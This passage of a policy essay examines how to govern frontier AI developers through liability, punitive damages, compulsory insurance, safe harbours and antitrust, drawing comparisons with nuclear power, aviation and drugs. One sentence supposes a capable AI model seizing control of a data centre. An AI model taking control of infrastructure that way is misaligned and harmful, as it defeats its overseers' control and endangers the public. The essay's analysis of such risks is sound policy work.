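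Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion, so its shareholders have more to lose than those of a smaller company, which should make them more cautious. But the shares would collapse after a catastrophe, and victims would have to collect from whatever remained. The company's cash and short-term investments at the end of June, plus the proceeds of its share sale in November, total about $211 billion before any later spending, roughly a tenth of the harm in the example. Limited liability protects shareholders such as Google and Amazon from losing more than their stakes.

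### Punishing the near misses

Weil proposes to collect some of the missing money before a catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* sets out a form of punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts would impose them when an AI system caused a smaller harm that showed it could have caused a far worse one. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for a developer's expected payments to roughly equal the harm it expects to cause.

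A simplified version shows how large these damages could be. Let *U* be the expected harm for which the developer would never pay, and *q* the chance that the same danger first produces a smaller case that reaches court. The punitive damages would be

U / q

In the example above, *U* is $20 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion. If *q* is 10 per cent, the court would award $150 billion, which a developer worth $500 billion might survive. If *q* is 1 per cent, the court would have to award $1.5 trillion, three times what the developer is worth. The method closes the whole gap only if *q* is at least 3 per cent, so it fails for dangers that give little warning. Weil concedes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does not handle such dangers well.

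A developer could also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, it might train its agents not to commit small break-ins while a more capable model could still seize control of a data centre. Weil acknowledged this risk in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have courts give heavy weight to how closely an accident is linked to the potential catastrophe, so that a developer would pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. A possible $150 billion award would still give a company a strong reason to conceal a near miss or settle with the victim in secret.

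American courts could not adopt this system easily. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said few awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the victim in the example had lost $1 billion, the ratio would be 150 to 1. In 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's damages would punish a company for harm that has not happened to anyone. Legislation could give developers fair warning, which was one of the Court's concerns, but awards of that size might still be unconstitutional.

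The estimates would be contentious too. Weil hopes AI safety researchers can help courts make them, but experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one witness put it at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, awards based on their estimates could differ a hundredfold.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on people outside the company. He is right about moderate harms, where courts can measure the loss afterwards. For catastrophes, his approach needs estimates at least as difficult as a regulator's, and courts would make them only after an accident. Weil also acknowledges that liability cannot charge a developer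 for the danger it creates by pushing rivals to hurry.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

Insurance could make a developer pay for some of the risk in advance. Weil's plan combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026). An insurer that inspected developers and charged careless ones more would act as a kind of private regulator with its own money at stake.

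AI is hard to insure because one fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $25 million. If all the companies depend on the same model, so that either all of them lose the money or none do, the expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion to cover a year in which they all do.

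The United States faced a more extreme version of this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies would not build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added public cover and limited the industry's total liability. Operators have since replaced most of the public money with a shared pool.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
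|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million |
| Second | All operators, after an accident | Up to $166 million per reactor, or about $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators pay for the second layer only if an accident exhausts the first, in instalments of about $25 million a year per reactor. For serious accidents they give up several legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The largest American test, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. A much worse accident could exceed the cap of roughly $16 billion many times over.

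Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure the harm above it. The subsidy's value depends on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody knows well. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998, which reduced the estimate to $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000 in 2008. Supporters reply that victims get a large fund and an easier claim in return, and that few other industries must pay for their competitors' accidents. The cap is a subsidy even on the lowest estimate, but victims might collect less from an uninsured company.

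Frontier developers could afford a similar pool. Six of them could match the nuclear fund with about $2.7 billion each, which Anthropic earns in roughly two weeks. They would also have a financial reason to watch one another's precautions, as nuclear operators do. But a $16 billion pool would cover less than 1 per cent of a $2 trillion catastrophe. If Congress capped liability at that amount, it would remove most of the deterrent that bankruptcy now provides. A better design would require developers to contribute to a pool but keep each one liable for damages above that amount.

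### What insurers sell now

Existing cover for frontier developers is tiny by comparison. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's recent revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims, according to the same report.

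Ordinary business insurance policies are starting to cover fewer AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. Specialists now cover some of the risks left out. Munich Re insures against AI systems performing worse than promised, and start-ups such as Armilla and AIUC arrange cover for businesses whose AI tools or agents fail. These products mostly protect companies that use AI, against losses small enough for insurers to price.

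Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission in November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to the non-profits' complaint reported by Athrappully. The warning is consistent with the cover insurers are offering, although companies have reason to list every conceivable danger in such filings because doing so protects them if investors later sue. A law that required full private cover for catastrophes would in practice ban frontier models, so lawmakers would have to require a lower amount or add public cover.

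### Should compliance protect a developer?

Developers would like a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they follow an approved standard. An early version of California's SB 813 offered one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification by an approved private body would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the developer had intentionally done wrong. Another version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving the victim to prove otherwise.

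The enacted law contains neither protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text on GovBuddy. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the clause unclear but expects that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. An audit could also count against the developer if it identified the weakness that later caused the harm. Under the companion law, AB 1405, audit reports must describe how the company fixed any deficiencies, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years.

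A complete safe harbour would remove the incentive to do better than the standard. In the earlier example of agent testing, suppose the standard required only isolation. A protected developer would save $20 million by leaving out monitoring, and other people would suffer $30 million more harm. Standards for frontier AI are still vague and quickly go out of date, so this would happen often.

According to Infocom, Amodei wants federal safety rules to supplement existing tort law, with companies remaining liable even when they comply. That is a significant concession from the head of a company that could lose a lot in court, though he has proposed it only in an outline of legislation. Keeping compliant companies liable is also the better rule for now, because it lets courts treat compliance as evidence of care without treating it as proof.

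Stronger protection from lawsuits would make more sense if a regulator had examined the particular model thoroughly. American law already takes a similar approach to medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device, after a detailed safety review, blocked many state lawsuits over its design. Review by an AI agency with comparable powers could justify limited protection for the dangers it had tested for, provided the developer had disclosed everything it knew.

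The Office of Rep. Liccardo proposes a different reward scheme. A government "referee" would identify the safest AI products and use them to set the standard for all developers. Those that met it would receive benefits such as protection from liability. The standard would rise whenever a developer improved its safeguards, so it would go out of date more slowly than a fixed rule. But even the safest product on the market may be too dangerous for its developer to deserve that protection.

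### Does liability favour large companies?

Without compulsory insurance, liability puts less pressure on small developers. A start-up worth $5 billion that created the same 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would expect to lose only $50 million, a hundredth of the $500 billion developer's expected loss. To avoid liability, large companies might also move dangerous work into thinly funded subsidiaries or buy it from small suppliers. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

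Compulsory insurance reverses the advantage, favouring large developers. Suppose every frontier developer needed $10 billion of cover against a 1 per cent annual risk. The premium would be at least $100 million. Anthropic earns that in about half a day, but it could equal a start-up's entire revenue. The largest companies might also persuade a regulator to accept their own cash in place of a policy. Some of the burden on small companies is justified, because their models can do as much damage as those of large ones. Lawmakers could limit the rest by basing the required cover on a model's tested capabilities and letting small developers buy it from a shared pool, so that a start-up with a harmless model would pay little.

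## Do safety rules entrench the largest developers?

Several safety rules, such as compulsory insurance, would burden a start-up more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Critics conclude that regulation will protect the leaders from competition, and some say that is its purpose. The evidence supports a narrower worry, that the leaders would benefit from rules that open-weight developers cannot meet and from customers who buy only from suppliers with audited models. The leaders would gain less from compliance costs, because American state laws spare small developers most of them and complying is cheap compared with computing.

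The charge of regulatory capture usually combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Compliance costs weigh more on small firms. This can happen even if no company lobbied for the rule. The evidence would be fewer new firms, or small firms losing market share, after a rule took effect.
- Leading companies shape rules to exclude rivals. The evidence would be a provision that a leader promoted, that costs its rivals more than itself, and that does little for safety.
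- Concentrated firms become too powerful to regulate. The evidence would be weak laws, unused penalties and officials who defer to the companies.

Critics often accuse the same developer of using safety rules to exclude rivals and of being too powerful to regulate. But a company trying to exclude rivals would ask for strict rules, while one too powerful to regulate would get lenient ones.

### The critics' case

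Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them. He warns that government-approved evaluators could end up like credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The SEC later approved a few more, but mergers had left only three by 2000. All three then gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. His warning applies to any law that approves evaluators without saying how new ones can qualify.

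Cohere's CEO, Gomez, thinks AI safety solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He has a commercial interest too. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) urged governments to choose "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, which is part of Cohere's sales pitch.

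In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued that rules that ignored market power could drive small companies out of business while the largest ones turned their wealth into political influence. He still holds that view, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware. He believes many developers' fears are sincere, but thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". He wants public authorities to set the rules, and cites the EU's compulsory tests as a better approach.

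Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes how a leading developer could gain from strict rules. Anthropic lets outside evaluators work in its offices and wants governments to require the same of its competitors. Taking a precaution alone puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, but a legal duty would impose the cost on its competitors too, which economists call raising rivals' costs. However, a sincerely careful company would ask for the same law, because it cannot afford expensive precautions for long while rivals skip them, so the request alone is little evidence of motive.

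Defenders of open-weight models object more specifically to rules that open developers could not meet. Customers can keep using an open model if its developer raises prices or goes out of business, which limits what the leaders can charge. But the developer cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it, however much it spends on compliance. Anthropic's head of federal affairs sees a role for states in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Depending on its wording, such a rule could ban new open-weight frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares restrictions like this to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs could not afford.

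Open models also pose a danger because anyone can remove their training to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the potential for misuse outweighs the benefit to security researchers. A fair rule would be based on the harm an open model could do without its safeguards, and would exempt less dangerous models.

### What compliance costs

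Suppose the law requires tests, audits and reports that cost any developer $20 million a year, enough to employ 50 specialists at $400,000 each. The table compares two invented developers. The smaller spends twice its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in early 2025, and the larger spends 55 per cent of its revenue, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

| $20 million as a share of | Developer with $500 million of revenue | Developer with $50 billion of revenue |
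|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4% | 0.04% |
| Gross profit, at a 50% margin | 8% | 0.08% |
| Computing costs | 2% | 0.07% |

Compliance costs the smaller developer a hundred times more as a share of revenue, but that cost would rarely prevent it from reaching the frontier. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, $50 billion of gross profit could support 3.33 developers that each spent $15 billion a year. Adding $20 million to each developer's costs leaves the number at 3.33.

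A compulsory delay could cost a start-up more than compliance does. The smaller developer spends at least $500 million a year more than it earns, so it uses up about $80 million of its investors' money in 60 days. If a delay postpones its next source of income by 60 days, the delay costs four times as much as a year of compliance.

Few published estimates of compliance costs cover frontier developers. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, though an opinion article is weak evidence for the size of a contract. At $200 million a year, that would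 be 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 40 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning about $500 million a year. The smaller company would have less for an evaluator to examine, though.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this burden by exempting small companies, as the American state laws do for those with less than $500 million in revenue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal would cover a developer of large models only if it earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also favours regulating large companies rather than particular models, as in banking and insurance. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) warns that Anthropic could pass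 a federal approval process based on model size while start-ups could not. Rules that apply only to large companies would largely address that concern.

A growing company would still face the whole $20 million bill as soon as it crossed the threshold. At a 50 per cent gross margin, it would need another $40 million of revenue to cover the cost. That is a small obstacle for a start-up whose revenue doubles every year. But even a legally exempt start-up would have to pay for the same audits if its customers insisted on them.

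### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how a rule can affect suppliers through their customers. Most websites use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors handle personal data. Websites could be punished under the GDPR for sharing this data improperly, so they had reason to use fewer vendors and choose them carefully.

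Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked 27,303 popular websites, most of which had mainly European visitors. Their software opened each home page as if from France and recorded which vendors the page contacted. They scanned the sites just before enforcement began on 25 May 2018, then 13 more times until early December. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, based on how many websites used each vendor.

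| Change since just before enforcement | After 1 week | After 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −14% | No real change |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |
| Concentration, social media vendors | +4% | −4% |

The overall concentration index rose from 146 to 171 in the first week, equivalent to a market shrinking from 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, while concentration among the other vendors fell by 6 per cent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, kept Google 99 per cent of the time.

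The first-week results are the most reliable. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because websites outside Europe also had to comply when they served Europeans. But three-quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the GDPR. Regulators also did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to smaller vendors because they stopped fearing punishment. A well-enforced law could have a more lasting effect.

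The 17 per cent increase had almost disappeared within seven months, so *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes too much when it cites the increase as evidence that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, makes a better case for lasting harm. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

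The GDPR covers companies of all sizes, so its direct costs are a poor guide to laws that exempt small AI developers. The behaviour of websites is more relevant. They kept Google without being required to, perhaps because many thought a large vendor was legally safer. A bank or hospital could reason the same way and buy only from an AI developer with a full audit. Governments could reduce large developers' advantage by offering small ones a cheap, voluntary audit that customers would recognise.

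### Lobbying and motives

US airline regulation is a classic example of rules that excluded rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier, as Townhall points out. No AI regulator has done anything similar, so the evidence of regulatory capture in AI is mostly about developers' access and influence.

The leading developers have access to lawmakers. Anthropic, for example, gave members of Congress its own draft bill. But the draft would have protected every developer's models from being blocked, which suggests that Anthropic was trying more to keep regulation weak than to exclude rivals.

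Researchers at RAND interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei and colleagues, 2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it or steer it towards some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and ten mentioned their influence over academic research. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how far companies have changed the law. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and that the draft the European Parliament approved did not classify them that way.

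Lobbying money comes from several sides. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. Meta, then the best-known American supporter of open models, spent more than $24 million, though on many subjects besides AI. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a less visible form of influence, in which legislators without technical expertise turn for help to the companies they want to regulate. More technical staff in government would reduce that dependence.

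Developers are not yet too powerful to regulate. The Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June 2026, and the EU can impose large fines. But a developer's size could protect it from regulation if hospitals, banks and government departments all came to rely on it, because suspending its model would disrupt all of them.

Amodei has answered his critics by listing decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He admits that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. But a company's motives for supporting a rule don't settle whether the rule is sound. Seat-belt makers profit from laws that require seat belts, and the laws still save lives. A more useful test is whether a rule reduces a real danger, and whether another rule could do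 so with less harm to competitors. Incident reporting passes this test easily, but a closed list of approved evaluators does not.

### Regulating prices and access

Narechania and Sitaraman, the legal scholars who fear a natural monopoly in AI, propose regulating developers like railways or electricity companies, funding competitors, creating a public alternative, and giving users a share of the profits. Goldstein and Salib reply that these remedies conflict, because utility regulation leaves a monopoly in place and controls it, while public funding is meant to create more competitors.

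Goldstein and Salib are most persuasive about price regulation. A utility regulator usually lets a company recover its costs plus a fair return. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on each of two research ideas and only one produces a successful model. If the regulator lets it recover only the successful investment plus a 10 per cent return, the developer gets back $5.5 billion of the $10 billion it spent, and it will avoid risky ideas. The regulator could let it recover the cost of failures too, but then customers would pay for bad research and the developer would have less reason to avoid it.

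Goldstein and Salib think doing nothing might be the best response to an AI monopoly for now. They believe the market may already be close to the balance of competition and profit that Aghion and Howitt consider best for innovation. The best-known evidence for such a balance is a 2005 study of British companies by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues, which found the most innovation at moderate levels of competition. That study cannot show whether frontier AI is near that point. Goldstein and Salib also leave aside companies that own several parts of the supply chain, so their argument gives little reason to oppose rules on how a supplier treats its competitors. Such rules would still let a developer charge a high price for a better model.

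Besanson proposes four such duties. Developers would have to give competing applications the same quality of service as their own, disclose how their assistants choose between products, offer fair and non-discriminatory terms, and explain who can use restricted models. He suggests the benefits could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, though this figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. The duties would need a safety exception so that a developer could refuse to sell a model with dangerous hacking skills to strangers. To prevent abuse, the developer could publish its criteria for refusal, apply them to its own product teams and let an evaluator check its refusals.

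### Separation, public computing and lawsuits

Von Thun suggested going further by separating ownership of cloud computing from ownership of AI models. The United States did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Separation would remove a cloud company's incentive to favour its own model. But it could also cut Google's AI business off from the profits and computing power that sustain it, leaving one fewer frontier developer. Limits on exclusive contracts and on cloud companies' stakes in developers would be less risky.

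Public computing would help smaller developers and researchers more than it would threaten the leaders. The EU plans "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One gigafactory could train a model at California's threshold in about a month. But at $2 an hour per chip, a year's use of it would be worth about $1.75 billion, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's recent annual computing bill. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-funded company could compete for staff when Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million. They would support a public project with a goal that the market neglects, and independent safety testing is a good candidate.

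Antitrust suits have begun to affect AI, but slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and later dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. In September 2025, a judge barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as for search. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over the use of ChatGPT in iPhones.

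A suit to restructure a leading developer would be much harder to win. American law does not forbid a company from being large, and courts rarely find that a firm with less than half the market has monopoly power. The FTC's attempt to break up Meta took almost five years and failed in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly. The lead in frontier AI could change hands many times in five years. Lawsuits are more useful for stopping particular contracts, and authorities can act faster still by blocking mergers.

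### Would breaking up the leaders help safety?

A break-up could make competition more dangerous. If a court split a developer into two companies with copies of the same model, neither would start with a lead. In the race model described earlier, a developer with no lead takes only the precautions it is forced to take. Thieves would also have two companies to steal the model from, and evaluators, who are already scarce, would have another developer to inspect.

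Smaller developers would be easier to punish, however. Suspending a developer with half the market would leave half of customers without a supplier, compared with a fifth if there were five equal developers. Regulators could get much of this benefit without a break-up by making it easier for customers to switch developers. Von Thun recommends interoperability rules, which would let customers move their data and agents between competing systems. A hospital that could change models within a day would have less reason to oppose suspending an unsafe one.

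The case for a break-up would be stronger if one developer gained a lasting lead, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Its customers would have no good alternative, and regulators would have no comparable company to judge it against. Regulators would need to enforce a minimum safety standard before the split, because the new companies would race each other from the first day.

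## Have other hazardous industries stayed concentrated, constrained and fast?

The case for breaking up the leading AI developers is weaker if regulators can hold a few large companies to strict safety rules, as they have in some older industries. American nuclear plants and passenger aircraft both became far safer under outside supervision. But neither industry has developed nearly as fast as frontier AI, and for about 60 years drug companies got less and less from each research dollar. The Bell telephone system was less dangerous, but it is a useful test of how concentration affects innovation because it was a regulated monopoly with one of the best laboratories in history.

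### Nuclear operators with a shared reputation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential panel had recommended. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect every plant and gives each one a confidential rating. Chief executives then meet and have to answer to one another for poor results. People who had watched these meetings told Claims Journal that the questioning was serious.

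INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but it can embarrass managers. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO wrote to the owner's board criticising the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

The operators accepted this treatment because a serious accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO transformed an industry with appalling safety practices. Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, points out that the operators also insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, and that a plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance. Most operators were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant.

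Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Plants ran at 56 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and close to 90 per cent two decades later. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the regulator.

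Both bodies also missed serious problems. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general found that the commission had let the owner postpone an inspection, partly to spare it the cost of an early shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) argues that independent government inspections remain the public's best protection because they look for hidden faults.

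Ownership of US nuclear reactors became more concentrated from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the three largest companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity and that the changes had made plants about 10 per cent more productive. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not worsened at the plants that changed hands, and had improved on some measures. Commercial pressure is therefore compatible with safety when inspectors know the technology well and plants lose money if safety problems shut them down.

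Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several start-ups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. A newcomer has less to lose from an accident than a company with 20 reactors, yet its accident could still ruin the other nuclear companies, a problem AI regulators would recognise.

### Why America stopped building reactors

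Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Since those cancellations, companies have planned from scratch and finished only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. Critics of the NRC blame regulation, especially rules that changed during construction and forced companies to redo work.

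Regulation seems to have been only part of the cause, because reactor orders collapsed before Three Mile Island, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as engineering and supervision rather than hardware. Safety rules account for some of that extra engineering, but so do poor management and low productivity on building sites. South Korea's costs fell as it built the same designs repeatedly, so strict safety rules need not make each plant more expensive than the last.

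### Two aircraft makers and a long fall in accidents

Boeing and Airbus have supplied nearly all large passenger jets since Boeing bought its last American rival in 1997. The fatal accident rate for commercial jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights (IATA, the airlines' trade body, 2026). The rate has fallen roughly 200-fold since 1959, though the two sources count slightly different aircraft.

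Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the improvement in safety to technology introduced with each new generation of aircraft. Investigators also publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same design. Innovation has been slow but steady. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the fuel efficiency of new aircraft improved by about 1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2019.

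The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new design is safe, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Some people on Boeing's payroll act as the FAA's representatives. The system saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists, and for decades it worked well enough that few people outside the industry worried about it.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

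Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320neo. It updated a 1967 design instead of starting again, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

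The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how information about this danger failed to reach the regulator:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
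- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because a new function might attract more scrutiny and require more training. One of the representatives agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission did not know about the change.
- Later in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered a Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure.

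The FAA was meanwhile delegating more certification work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated tasks included the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the number killed on board to 346. China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

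Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still misunderstood MCAS and its representatives at Boeing were not independent enough. The failure is more worrying because it happened mostly within the rules. Nothing required the representatives to pass on their concerns, so many of their omissions were legal.

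Boeing also had little to fear from ordinary penalties. In 2015 it paid $12 million to settle a series of safety cases, about 0.015 per cent of its gross profit over the preceding five years. The grounding of the MAX cost it around $20 billion. Airlines could not easily punish the company by switching, because Airbus was the only alternative and had a waiting list of several years.

The FAA took back responsibility for issuing final safety certificates for each MAX in 2019, and for each 787 in 2022. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) still found weaknesses in the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks, and the agency found similar production quality whoever issued them. The FAA (2026) says it returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. The comparison covers only factory quality, so it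 does not show whether Boeing's staff would now report a design flaw like the one in MCAS.

### Drugs that need approval before sale

Drug companies face the strictest regulation of the four industries. Since 1962 a company has had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is both safe and effective. This usually requires three phases of human trials, which take years. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. Companies run the trials themselves, but the FDA inspects the data and can refuse approval.

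Victims can also sue. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the label gave too little warning. Manufacturers of high-risk medical devices have more protection from lawsuits. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes, and later paid $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

Approval has not caught every danger. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that about a third of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a significant safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning. The typical problem emerged about four years after approval, because trials with a few thousand patients cannot detect rare harms.

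The drug industry has also stayed less concentrated than the others. A few dozen large companies pay for late trials and sell drugs worldwide, while small ones discover many of the candidates and sell or license them. This lets newcomers take part without paying for late trials, but it also lets companies buy a future competitor's drug to stop its development. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that 5 to 7 per cent of acquisitions in their sample had this purpose.

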